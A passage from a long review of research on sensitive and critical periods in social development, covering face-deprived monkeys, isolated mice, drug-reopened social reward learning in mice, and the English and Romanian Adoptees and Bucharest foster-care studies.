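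The researchers also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 photographs showing both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives. They also reexamined Sugita's statistics. His deprived monkeys had looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in his normal monkeys. The same was true of telling faces apart.

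Their criticism weakens Sugita's claim but doesn't refute it, because a result that misses significance in a small group may still reflect a real preference. Sugita also compared faces with objects, whereas Arcaro and colleagues' main analysis compared faces with hands, the most important moving things in their monkeys' lives. An animal could prefer hands to faces and still prefer faces to objects such as hammers. Sugita's monkeys were Japanese macaques rather than rhesus macaques, and the two species may differ.

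Age may also matter, because Arcaro and colleagues showed their deprived monkeys no pictures of faces in the first 90 days, and a bias present at birth could have faded by then. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, cites tests of three-week-old rhesus monkeys with no experience of faces that suggest a coarse early representation. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a bias that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. Most of the results fit a coarse early bias that needs experience to become useful, similar to the bias in chicks, but the experiments do not settle the question.

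*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review by the team behind the masked-keeper experiment, reports that even when the deprived monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective areas never became as strong as those of normal monkeys. A critical period may have ended, or the monkeys may have kept learning less about faces because they looked at them less.

The three monkeys raised without seeing faces had much better social lives than Harlow's isolates. They were lively and curious during the deprivation, and all three joined groups of juveniles and fitted in normally. Three animals are very few, but the contrast suggests that an infant monkey needs a partner that responds to it more than it needs to see a face. Missing faces can also alter the cortex of an animal that is not otherwise disturbed, so the isolates that could not use a partner's expression to avoid a shock may have lacked the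 skill, rather than being too disturbed to use it. This is uncertain because Arcaro and colleagues measured looking and brain activity, not cooperation.

### Mice isolated after weaning

Mice usually leave their mothers at 21 days old, and experimenters can then house them alone for a chosen period. *Adaptive myelination from fish to man* describes a 2012 study in which Manabu Makinodan and colleagues isolated mice at different ages and examined the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that contributes to social behaviour and planning. They focused on myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres, and on oligodendrocytes, the cells that make it.

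Makinodan and colleagues found that mice isolated during their fourth and fifth weeks had thinner myelin, simpler oligodendrocytes and several behavioural deficits, while mice isolated after the sixth week did not. Isolation also lowered production of the signalling protein neuregulin. Removing its receptor, ErbB3, from oligodendrocytes caused the same deficits, so social contact seems to affect myelin partly through this signal. *White-Matter Repair as a Novel Therapeutic Target for Early Adversity* puts the sensitive period at 21 to 35 days of age and describes the deficits as not easily reversed later in life.

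The end of this period may be less sharp than it looks. The same review of myelination cites a second group, which found that isolating adult mice for eight weeks thinned their myelin. The adult cortex therefore also depends on company, although isolation may take longer to affect it. Some of the damage can also be treated. *Altered Behavior in Mice Socially Isolated During Adolescence* cites work in which increasing myelination restored some behaviours in isolated adult mice. *Myelin dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment on young mice in which preventing the drop in nerve-cell firing caused by isolation was enough to restore normal production of oligodendrocytes. This suggests that these cells respond to brain activity, which company normally provides.

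A newer experiment shows how hard it is to say what isolation does to social behaviour. Yamamuro, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Continued post-weaning social isolation is associated with persistent, sex-specific changes in sociability*, housed 40 mice alone from day 21 and another 56 mice in groups of four. They filmed the mice in groups for 15 hours at a time, starting on days 35, 49 and 63. The isolated mice generally kept further apart. They also had fewer encounters at day 35, but the difference was no longer significant by day 63. The effects varied with sex and time of day.

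Yamamuro and colleagues point out a serious confound. The group-housed mice met cage mates they had always lived with, while the isolated mice met littermates they had not seen for at least two weeks and had probably forgotten, so some of the distance between them could be ordinary caution towards strangers. The isolation also continued throughout the study, so the study cannot show whether the first two weeks matter most. Earlier studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Some reported that isolated mice became more sociable, and others that young adult females became less so. The evidence for a window is therefore stronger for myelin formation than for sociability.

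### The adolescent window for social reward

Mice also seem to go through a period when they learn especially readily that company is pleasant. In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA* (2019), Nardou, Lewis and colleagues let mice explore a box with two kinds of bedding. Each mouse then spent a day on one kind with other mice and a day on the other kind alone. If it later spent more time on the bedding it had shared, it had learned that company was rewarding.

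The researchers tested male mice at 14 ages between 21 and 112 days. The preference peaked at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and was gone by 98 days. Females followed much the same pattern. Mice aged 42 and 98 days developed equal preferences for a place where they had received cocaine, so adults had not lost the ability to learn about rewards in general.

Nardou and colleagues call this a critical period, but their experiment meets only part of Knudsen's definition. They showed that learning declines with age, and they did not test whether depriving young mice of company causes a permanent loss.

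They then tried to reverse the decline. A single dose of MDMA (ecstasy) at 96 days of age restored the preference two days later in a group of 11 mice, while 13 mice given salt water showed no preference. Cocaine did not restore the preference. MDMA's effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and had faded by four weeks. The drug had no such effect on mice that were alone when they received it.

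The mechanism involves oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal between nerve cells, in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area of the brain. In young mice, oxytocin weakens certain connections there, and this weakening seems to be how the animal learns that company is rewarding. By 90 days oxytocin has much less effect, apparently because the cells have fewer receptors for it. MDMA restored the response. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented the reopening, and stimulating the oxytocin fibres with light reproduced the reopening without MDMA.

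*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to four more drugs, with 9 to 18 mice in each main test. The window stayed open for less than a week after ketamine, two weeks after psilocybin, three after LSD and at least four after ibogaine. Drugs whose effects last longer in humans kept the window open longer. One reason for caution is that age accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the mice's scores in the researchers' model of the normal decline, so individual mice differed widely from the average curve.

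Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues in Kraków presented a more direct challenge in *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults* (2025). They ran a similar test on male and female mice aged about 33, 38 and 43 days, and on adults. Adolescents developed a weaker preference for the social bedding than adults, the reverse of the earlier pattern. They also had a weaker preference for a place where they had eaten treats. As in Nardou's experiment, age made no significant difference when the reward was cocaine.

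Misiołek and colleagues gave each mouse three days with company and three alone, compared with one of each in the earlier work. The extra practice might have helped the adults catch up, but it would not explain why adolescents did worse. When the Kraków team analysed only the mice that had begun by preferring the isolation bedding, the age difference was no longer significant, so their result is not very robust either. They did not test MDMA or any of the other drugs that had reopened the window, so their study does not contradict those results. But if adults can learn the association with enough practice, the drugs may speed up slower learning rather than restore a lost ability.

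### What opens and closes a window

Several processes seem to control these periods, and researchers do not yet know how they work together. Inhibition is one of the best-supported processes. *Unveiling GABA and Serotonin Interactions During Neurodevelopment to Re-Open Adult Critical Periods*, a 2025 review, describes GABA and serotonin as controlling plasticity in both development and adulthood. In the chick experiments, drugs acting on GABA receptors could prevent imprinting or prolong the period in which it happens. Isolation seems to upset the balance between excitation and inhibition in the prefrontal cortex of mice.

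Nardou and colleagues' 2023 study compared gene activity in the open and closed states and found differences in genes for the extracellular matrix, the mesh of molecules between cells. They propose that reorganising this mesh is a common step by which the different drugs reopen the window. Myelin may also help to stabilise circuits once they have formed. Its development depends on social experience, so isolation may cause an animal's circuits to mature abnormally rather than just later. That would differ from the kittens kept in darkness, whose visual cortex stayed open to change for months.

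The drugs reopen the social window through different mechanisms. Blocking one serotonin receptor prevented LSD and psilocybin from reopening it, but did not stop MDMA or ketamine. None of the drugs changed the ordinary strength of the connections that the researchers recorded, but they did change how readily oxytocin could alter those connections afterwards, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. Much of this evidence comes from the nucleus accumbens, which is not part of the cortex, so it can only suggest how windows in the cortex close.

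### Whether closure is permanent

The critical periods for imprinting and social reward seem to close at least partly because of an active brake. Experimenters delayed closure in chicks and reopened the window for a few weeks in adult mice, which would not be possible if the capacity had disappeared. But extra thyroid hormone could not keep imprinting going past about ten days, and the mice's window closed again once the drug's effect wore off.

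The deficits in the monkeys' face patches and in the myelin of isolated mice are closer to lasting losses. Ordinary exposure to faces did not bring the patches up to normal strength, and the effects of early isolation on myelin were hard to undo. But the monkeys received only ordinary experience, without any treatment to make the cortex more plastic. If the same brake on plasticity exists in that part of the cortex, they might have recovered more with it lifted.

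Lifting the brake would not be enough by itself, because the animal would still need the experience it missed. The mice that received MDMA alone did not regain the preference. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* proposes a similar approach for patients, in which the drug would open the window and the therapist would provide a safe setting for revising old memories.

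## Romanian children adopted into British families

Experimenters may not assign children to neglect the way they assign mice to isolation. In the 1980s, however, Romania's state institutions severely neglected the infants in their care, and British families adopted some of them after Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter and his colleagues recruited 165 of these adopted children for the English and Romanian Adoptees study and have since followed them into their twenties.

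### The institutions and the natural experiment

*Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* (Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions in the institutions as ranging from poor to appalling. The children had too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any personal care. A later study of the same group, *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, adds that they lacked toys and spent their days confined to cots. Most were badly stunted and far behind in their development when they reached Britain.

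Studies of children in care usually struggle to separate the effects of care from the effects of what led to it. A child may enter an institution because of illness or a troubled family, and those who leave early may be the ones who were doing best. Thapar and Rutter (2019), in *Do natural experiments have an important future*, argue that the Romanian case largely avoids both problems, because the children entered very early and almost none left before 1989. How long a child stayed therefore depended mostly on the child's age when the regime fell. The children then moved abruptly into stable and mostly well-off families, so continuing hardship is unlikely to explain much of their later outcomes.

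The 165 children arrived between February 1990 and September 1992, aged from two weeks to 43 months. To separate the effects of deprivation from those of adoption, the researchers also recruited 52 British adoptees who had joined their families before the age of six months and had never suffered deprivation. They assessed both groups at ages 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25, relying mainly on questionnaires and interviews with parents, along with IQ tests and, from age 11, the adoptees' own reports of emotional and conduct problems. To measure disinhibited social engagement, interviewers asked whether the child was too friendly with strangers, made intrusive remarks to people they had just met, and seemed unaware of social boundaries.

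About 90% of the sample took part at 15 and about 75% in their twenties, which left 39 British and 122 Romanian adoptees. Kennedy and colleagues found that those who dropped out after 15 had resembled those who stayed in sex, IQ and the rate of deprivation-related problems, so the losses probably did not distort the results much. They did make small differences harder to detect.

### Above and below six months

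*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) divided the Romanian adoptees into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent longer. The first group included 21 children who had gone straight from their birth families to their adoptive ones. The researchers chose the six-month cutoff because earlier analyses had found a jump in problems among children with six to twelve months of deprivation.

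Kennedy and colleagues found very different rates of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the two Romanian groups, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found that the groups' lives as young adults also differed greatly.

| | British adoptees | Romanian, under six months | Romanian, over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD at 15 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 19% |
| ADHD at 22 to 25 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
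| Unemployed as a young adult | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |
| No qualification above GCSE, the English exam at 16 | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |

ADHD and unemployment show a clear step. The change in the last two rows looks more gradual, and the Romanian groups did not differ significantly in education. The increase in ADHD after 15 may be partly due to a change of method, since the researchers interviewed parents when the children were 15 but gave the parents a questionnaire later. Nine people first met the criteria as adults, but they had shown more ADHD-like behaviour than usual since age six.

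Beyond six months, more time in an institution seemed to make little difference. At 15, 21.4% of those with six to 24 months of deprivation had ADHD, compared with 16.7% of those with more than 24 months. The figures in adulthood were 34.4% and 23.1%. Neither difference was significant, and both were the opposite of what one would expect if each extra month did more harm.

Inattention and overactivity, disinhibited social engagement, and autism-like features lasted into adulthood in the group with more than six months of deprivation. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) combined the last two into a single score for 170 of the Romanian and British adoptees. Scores at 15 correlated at 0.70 with scores in young adulthood, whereas the correlation for emotional symptoms was 0.30. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism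 arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) estimated that, at the start of the follow-up, disinhibition was about one and a half times as high in children with more than six months of deprivation as in the comparison group, and twice as high in those of them with marked autistic features.

Low IQ mostly did not last into adulthood. The same analysis estimated average starting IQs of about 101 for children with little or no deprivation, 88 for most of those deprived for more than six months, and 80 for those with marked autistic features. At ages 6 and 11, an IQ below 80 was much more common among the long-stay children than among the British adoptees, but by their early twenties the rates no longer differed.

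Emotional problems, by contrast, emerged late. The groups differed little in depression and anxiety at 11 and 15, but the long-stay group had far more symptoms as young adults, which a follow-up ending at 15 would have missed. Golm, Maughan and colleagues (2020), in *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety*, traced a path from deprivation through early problems such as inattention to unemployment and poor friendships, which in turn predicted the emotional problems. Rizeq and colleagues found that trouble with peers at 15 predicted later emotional symptoms only among people with more than six months of deprivation. The effect was modest, and other kinds of stressful events did not show this pattern. Much of the late distress may therefore come from living with the earlier difficulties.

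Fifteen people, about a fifth of the long-stay group, had none of the problems at any assessment. Nobody has established what protected them.

Verhulst (2017), in *Early life deprivation*, a comment published alongside the main results, asks whether some of the symptoms were adaptations. Where caregivers keep changing, approaching any nearby adult may be a sensible strategy, and an overactive child may get more attention. If so, the children learned accurately from a bad environment, but they kept behaving this way through 20 years in a family where the lesson no longer applied. Verhulst doubts that adaptation explains all the symptoms, since the emotional problems seen in adulthood had not been present earlier.

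The researchers measured values much less thoroughly than symptoms. At 15, the adoptees whose ADHD followed deprivation did not have the conduct problems, such as fighting and dishonesty, that often accompany the disorder. But as adults, those with ADHD scored high for callous-unemotional traits, meaning they showed little guilt, empathy or concern for others.

### Quasi-autism

Rutter's team found that 20 of the children met the clinical criteria for autism between the ages of four and six. Another eight scored above the threshold on a screening questionnaire at 11 or 12. All 28 had spent more than six months in an institution. The researchers later excluded two who had other biological risk factors, such as foetal alcohol syndrome, leaving 26 of the 101 children then counted in the long-stay group.

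The autistic symptoms in some of these children were surprising because autism has a strong genetic component, and earlier research had ruled out ordinary differences in parenting as a main cause. The children were also unusual in that they approached other people more than autistic children generally do, and many were girls. They had intense interests in things such as light switches, watches and new £10 notes. Some seemed to be improving between the ages of four and six, so Rutter called the condition quasi-autism.

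The early improvement did not continue. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues compared the 26 quasi-autistic adoptees with 75 other long-stay adoptees and 116 people who had little or no deprivation. In their early twenties, the quasi-autistic group still had more communication problems and repetitive behaviour. Their communication had become somewhat worse since childhood, while their repetitive behaviour had eased a little. In this group, 59% were unemployed, compared with 26% of the other long-stay adoptees and 11% of those with little or no deprivation. Half had never lived independently, and 57% had ever had a romantic relationship, compared with 86% of the other long-stay adoptees. But they were about as satisfied as the others with their lives and their relationships with their adoptive parents.

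The 26 children with quasi-autism had spent an average of 18.5 months in an institution, and the other 75 had spent 19.3 months, so longer deprivation does not explain which children developed quasi-autism. The other 75 had milder symptoms, but still more autistic symptoms than children with little or no deprivation. This suggests that quasi-autism is the severe end of a range rather than a separate condition.

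*What Is Distinctive About Autism Arising Following Severe Institutional Deprivation?* (Rodriguez-Perez, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) compared the 26 adoptees with autistic young people from two London districts who had been diagnosed in early childhood (21 aged 11 and 24 aged 15). At 11, the London group had more symptoms overall, but at 15 the groups did not differ in communication, social reciprocity or repetitive behaviour. The two groups had similar levels of emotional, conduct and attention problems at both ages.

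Some differences remained. At 15, 82% of the quasi-autistic adoptees asked socially inappropriate questions, compared with 46% of the London group, which may reflect the adoptees' disinhibition with strangers. Only 23% of the adoptees had to do things in a particular way, compared with 75% of the London group. Sixteen of the 26 adoptees were girls, compared with nine of the 45 in London. The groups were small and the data came from a parent questionnaire, but the results suggest that the two conditions have much in common even if they begin differently. If deprivation was the cause, early surroundings can produce a lasting social impairment much like autism, which usually has largely genetic origins.

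Parents reported on the questionnaire whether their child tried to comfort a parent who was sad or hurt. At 11, 28% of the quasi-autistic adoptees did not try, compared with 2% of the British adoptees, and at 15 the figures were 32% and 2%. By 23, three of the 20 remaining quasi-autistic adoptees did not try, compared with three of 38 British adoptees, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A single question to parents is weak evidence about kindness, but this behaviour seems to have recovered better than friendship did. At 23, 60% of the quasi-autistic group had no particular or best friend, compared with 5% of the British adoptees.

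### Nutrition, selection and genes

These findings would be least relevant to AGI if hunger explained them. Hunger is hard to rule out because the institutions that neglected the children also underfed them. Kennedy and colleagues classed children as subnourished if their weight on arrival was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the British norm, and many met this definition. Poor nutrition can slow brain growth, as Ho and King noted, so it probably contributed to the delays the families saw at first.

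Malnutrition is less likely to account for the lasting social problems. Many of the children caught up in growth once they had enough to eat, and their IQ scores improved over the following years, but disinhibition and autism-like features remained. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues (2023) point to reports of autistic symptoms in children from less severe institutions, and in adopted children who had suffered maltreatment or disrupted care. Harlow's surrogate-raised monkeys drank and grew normally, but as adults they would not breed. This evidence is not conclusive, because weight is a crude measure of nutrition and a brain might not recover from early hunger as fully as a body does. The Romanian data suggest that neglect caused much of the social damage, but they cannot show how much would have remained if the children had been well fed.

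Selection could also explain the results if parents tended to give up children who were already developing abnormally. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues think this very unlikely for autism, because most of the children entered the institutions in their first few months, when signs of autism are hard to detect. Families that used the institutions may have had more of the risk factors that come with poverty, such as complications in pregnancy, but the known effects of these factors are far too small to explain 26 cases in 101.

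The Romanian children who left early are a useful check because they came from the same country as those who left later and presumably had similar genes and prenatal risks. Yet they developed about as well as the British adoptees on most measures. The researchers also compared how often variants in a few candidate genes occurred in the two Romanian groups, but this is a weak test because a few genes are a poor measure of overall inherited risk.

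The groups differed before birth. A third of the long-stay adoptees had a low birthweight, compared with 22% of the other Romanian children and 12% of the British ones, although the difference between the two Romanian groups was not significant. King's College London's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* reports that the study could not control for smoking or drug use during pregnancy, though the researchers thought the two Romanian groups were unlikely to differ much in this respect. Overall, the evidence makes it hard to attribute the six-month step to inherited or prenatal differences.

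### Whether the step marks a critical period

The pattern resembles a critical period. Children who left the institutions before six months did well, while those who left later had much higher rates of problems that 20 years of good care did not remove. The rates did not rise further with longer stays, which also fits, since a child who has already missed a necessary experience cannot miss it again. On this reading, something in the second half of the first year is essential, and an engineer would want to find out what it is.

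However, the study cannot separate the effect of age at leaving from that of time spent in institutions, the problem Ho and King described, because most of the children entered at almost the same age. The harm might come from missing family care during a particular period of infancy, or from spending more than about six months in terrible conditions at any age. To tell these apart, researchers would need children who first entered an institution later, such as at age two, and stayed a year. Makinodan and colleagues were able to do this with mice by isolating them at different ages. King's College London says the study could not determine whether there is a window when children are more vulnerable.

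Verhulst agrees that the step supports a sensitive period but does not rule out a cumulative effect. For example, children might cope with a few months of neglect but show damage once it lasts past some threshold. The flat rates after six months count against the simplest cumulative effect, in which each month adds a little more risk, but they are not very reliable. Only 60 long-stay adoptees had usable ADHD data in adulthood, and British families who adopted two- or three-year-olds might have chosen children who seemed to be coping, which would have hidden some of the harm from longer stays.

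Verhulst notes that when the children were six, the number with several impairments rose more steadily with time in the institution, and the sharp step appeared at age 11. This may be because the children who left last had had less time to recover. A child who arrived at 43 months had spent less than two and a half years with an adoptive family by their sixth birthday. If so, the results at six reflected both lasting harm and unfinished recovery, and the results at 11 are a better guide to lasting harm.

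The results also do not meet Knudsen's definition of a critical period. A fifth of the long-stay adoptees had no problems, so they either did not need what the institutions failed to provide or got enough of it from somewhere. Verhulst points out that one would not expect IQ to recover if a critical period had ended. Different abilities may have different periods, though, so IQ could recover while social behaviour did not. A sensitive period for social development is a reasonable interpretation of the results, but they do not establish a critical period or show which experience the children missed.

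### Therapy and support at school

Good adoptive homes didn't remove the social problems, but more specialised help may have made a difference. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) looked at the help that the 165 Romanian adoptees had received by age 11. Forty-four had received psychological therapy, defined as at least two sessions with a mental health professional who identified a disorder. Seventy-four had received special educational support, defined as attending a special school, having an individual education plan or repeating a year. Some children had received both.

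The researchers estimated how each person's symptoms and IQ changed between the ages of 11 and about 23. Those who had received therapy or school support improved more in autistic symptoms, disinhibition, ADHD and IQ, after adjusting for sex, age, time in the institution and bad experiences with family or peers. When analysed separately, therapy predicted improvement in disinhibition and ADHD, and school support predicted improvement in autistic symptoms and IQ. The associations were modest, and the models explained about 15% of the differences between people. Neither kind of help predicted better mental health in adulthood.

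If the help caused the improvement, the harm from early deprivation is more treatable than its persistence suggests. But children with more autistic symptoms at 11 were more likely to have received some help from professionals (51 of 80, compared with 27 of the 70 with fewer symptoms). Children who start with severe symptoms have more room to improve, and unusually high scores tend to be lower at the next measurement even without treatment. The children who got help might therefore have improved more even without it.

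Two other results in the same analysis suggest that this is a real problem. Before adjustment, children who had suffered more bullying, stressful events or poor maternal mental health also improved more in autism and ADHD symptoms. Even after adjustment, longer institutional deprivation was associated with greater improvement in autistic symptoms, disinhibition and IQ. The more plausible explanation is that these children started with more severe problems, since bullying and extra months in an orphanage are very unlikely to have helped anyone.

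To reduce this problem, the researchers divided the sample at the median for autistic symptoms and repeated the analysis in each half. The associations were often similar in size, but most were statistically significant only in the half with more symptoms. The split only partly reduces the problem, because children within each half still differed in severity. Parents who sought out a therapist may also have supported their children in other ways, and nobody recorded which therapies the children received.

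Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues accept that their results cannot prove causation. They argue that a randomised trial would be neither ethical nor feasible, because it would withhold potentially useful help from vulnerable children. However, another team had already run one in Bucharest, assigning some institutionalised children to foster care at random.

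## The Bucharest trial of foster care

The English and Romanian Adoptees study showed how children fared after they left an institution, but not how they would have fared if they had stayed, because it followed no children who remained in Romania. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project did follow such children, and its researchers chose at random which ones would leave institutions for foster care.

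Assigning the children by lot mattered because people disagreed about what was wrong with them. According to the magazine Aeon, many Romanian officials in 1999 firmly believed that the children's behavioural problems were innate and had led their parents to give them up. On that view, the children would do better in orphanages than in families. Comparing children in institutions with children in families could not refute this, since families might have picked the healthier ones. If chance decides who leaves the institutions, innate problems and difficult births should be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference that appears later is probably due to the care.

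### How the trial worked

*Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) describes the plan for the project, which Charles Zeanah, Charles Nelson and Nathan Fox led. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the results. The researchers screened 187 children in six Bucharest institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of foetal alcohol syndrome. The remaining 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old, and their parents had left them at birth or soon after.

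The researchers wrote each child's number on a slip of paper, with siblings sharing a slip, and drew the slips from a hat. Sixty-eight children went to foster families, and 68 continued with whatever care the state provided, which the researchers called care as usual. At the start, the two groups did not differ measurably in mental development, body size or the share of their lives they had spent in an institution. The researchers also recruited 72 Bucharest children of similar ages who lived with their own parents.

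Bucharest had almost no foster care when the study began, so the team created its own. It chose 56 families, and Romanian social workers visited them often, with regular advice from American clinicians. The social workers helped foster parents understand behaviour that came from life in an institution, and encouraged them to commit to the child emotionally as well as practically. The children were 22.6 months old on average when they moved in, and their ages ranged from almost seven months to 33 months. When the children were 54 months old, the trial ended and the Romanian government took over support of the families.

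Child protection authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the researchers promised not to interfere. Romania was reforming its system at the time, and many children moved as a result. By 54 months, only 20 children in the care-as-usual group still lived in institutions, and by the age of 18 all but 13 had gone to a family. Many foster placements also broke down. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12 the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution.

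The researchers still analysed every child in the group to which they were first randomly assigned, which is called intent-to-treat analysis. Regrouping the children by where they actually lived would have reintroduced selection bias, since children who are easier to care for may find families sooner. Intent-to-treat analysis probably understates the benefit of family life, because the groups' experiences became more alike over time. By adolescence, the trial was mostly comparing children who had joined a well-supported family early with children who had joined an ordinary family later.

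### The ethical objection

Half of the children in the trial initially stayed in institutions that most developmental scientists already thought harmful. A writer on the Global Bioethics Blog (2008) asked whether anyone had really been uncertain that foster care was better. Many bioethicists think a randomised trial is ethical only if there is such uncertainty, which they call equipoise. The writer noted that the researchers had stipulated that no foster child could go back to an institution, which suggests that they expected foster care to be better. The writer also asked what had happened to the children who stayed in institutions, and why there had apparently been no local ethical review.

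The investigators replied that the evidence for foster care came from fewer than a dozen studies, which all favoured it but were small and not randomised. Romania's secretary of state for child protection had invited them because his government was debating the question. Without the study, all 136 children would probably have stayed in institutions, and no child remained in one because of the study. Local child protection commissions and the health ministry approved the project, and an ad hoc committee of academics and officials reviewed its ethics in 2002, a year after it began. The investigators returned to these issues in *Case Study in Ethics of Research* (Zeanah, Fox and Nelson, 2012).

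The reply's argument from equipoise is weaker than its claim that the trial left no child worse off, since the investigators accepted that most specialists already preferred family care. Even the stronger claim leaves some difficulty, because the team had early evidence that foster care was helping and lacked the money to offer it to everyone. The researchers announced the preliminary results at a press conference attended by government ministries, and Romania later banned placing children under two in institutions unless they were severely disabled. *Science Into Policy for the Benefit of Children*, an editorial published with King and colleagues' analysis, credits the trial with changing practice and policy around the world.

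The promise that foster children would never return to institutional care seems to have been hard to keep. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) states that some children in the foster group later returned.

### Effects across nearly 20 years

King and colleagues combined 7,088 scores from the 130 children who took part in at least one follow-up. Follow-ups took place at 30, 42 and 54 months, and at 8, 12 and 16 to 18 years. To compare different tests, they expressed every score in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the children's scores varied. Overall, the foster group did 0.26 standard deviations better on IQ, growth and brain activity combined, and had psychiatric symptoms 0.25 standard deviations lower.

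These averages hide large differences between outcomes. In the table, positive numbers mean that foster care helped.

| Outcome | Effect of foster care, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment symptoms | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
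| Anxiety and depression | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 | -0.05 to 0.32 |
| Alpha rhythm in the brain's electrical activity | 0.06 | -0.16 to 0.29 |
| ADHD symptoms | 0.05 | -0.15 to 0.24 |

Foster care helped most with IQ, disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks comfort from a caregiver or responds to it, although the investigators had designed the program to improve relationships rather than intelligence. Foster care did not measurably reduce ADHD symptoms. Among the British adoptees, ADHD was much more common in those who had spent over six months in an institution, and every child in the Bucharest trial was older than that when they moved. The damage may already have happened by then, or attention problems may respond less to a change of care.

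The overall benefit stayed about the same size as the children grew up, whereas the gains from many early childhood programmes fade. Two outcomes changed with age. The benefit for reactive attachment was largest in early childhood, while that for aggression and rule-breaking grew from near zero to moderate in adolescence. Boys and girls gained about equally overall, but girls gained more in IQ.

Some of the differences in symptoms may reflect who filled in the questionnaires, since foster parents may describe a child more generously than institution staff would. This can't explain the gains in IQ and growth, which did not depend on anyone's opinion.

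### Attachment, disinhibition and daily life

When the children were 42 months old, the researchers watched each one in the Strange Situation, a test in which a caregiver leaves a young child in an unfamiliar room and then returns. The test resembles Harlow's test of infant monkeys with and without their cloth mothers. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (Hare, Psouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that more of the foster children were securely attached, and that they scored higher for security.

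*Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, a study of foster care in Germany, notes that disinhibited social engagement declined more slowly in the Bucharest trial than inhibited, withdrawn behaviour did. Disinhibition also persisted into adulthood in the British adoptees who had spent longest in institutions, despite years in good homes. The British and Bucharest findings are compatible, because the British study measured how much disinhibition remained, and the Bucharest trial measured how much worse it would have been without early foster care.

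When the children were 16, the researchers measured their irritability, a tendency towards anger and frustration that often accompanies other psychiatric problems. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores of 3.82 for care as usual and 2.59 for foster care on a 12-point scale. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the children's anger and distress before random assignment.

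By about age 18, the foster group also had better practical skills. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis of 93 participants' ability to communicate, look after themselves and get on with others. On average, the foster group functioned at the level of a 15.2-year-old and the care-as-usual group at the level of a 12.5-year-old.

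Foster care did not clearly improve what the adolescents understood about seeking and giving support. Hare and colleagues tested 121 participants at 16 on their understanding of a secure base, someone a child can turn to when frightened and explore from when calm. Each participant made up four stories from lists of prompt words, including one about telling a parent that a maths test had gone badly. Coders who did not know the participants' histories scored each story on a seven-point scale for how far a character noticed the distress, offered help and solved the problem. The foster group averaged 3.79 and the care-as-usual group 3.60, a difference that was not significant.

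The early advantage in attachment may therefore have faded, but the study could easily have missed a small effect, because a story test also measures skill at telling stories and only 93 of the participants had ever lived in an institution. In Byrnes's terms, though, a person's expectations about who will help them are learned content, so it would not be surprising if they kept changing as the person met new caregivers.

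Ratings of the quality of care when the children were 8 and 12 were significantly related to their story scores at 16, but ratings at 30, 42 and 54 months were not. The rating method also changed. At 30 and 42 months, coders who did not know which group each child was in scored an hour and a half of video. From 54 months, two staff members who knew the families gave their overall impressions. The later ratings may predict the scores better because they drew on much longer acquaintance with the families.

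### Age at placement

The researchers randomised which children went to foster care, but not the age at which they went. Comparisons between children who moved earlier and later are therefore only correlational, although a child's age at the move depended largely on their age when the study began. Older children still in institutions might have been those relatives and adoptive parents had passed over.

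The first results suggested a dividing line at two years. At 42 months, children who had moved to foster care before 24 months averaged 91.5 on a test of infant development, compared with 80.0 for those who had moved later. At 54 months, the average IQs were 85.8 and 76.4. A teaching guide from the Association for Psychological Science says the trial documented critical developmental periods, with the largest improvements in children who moved before 24 months.

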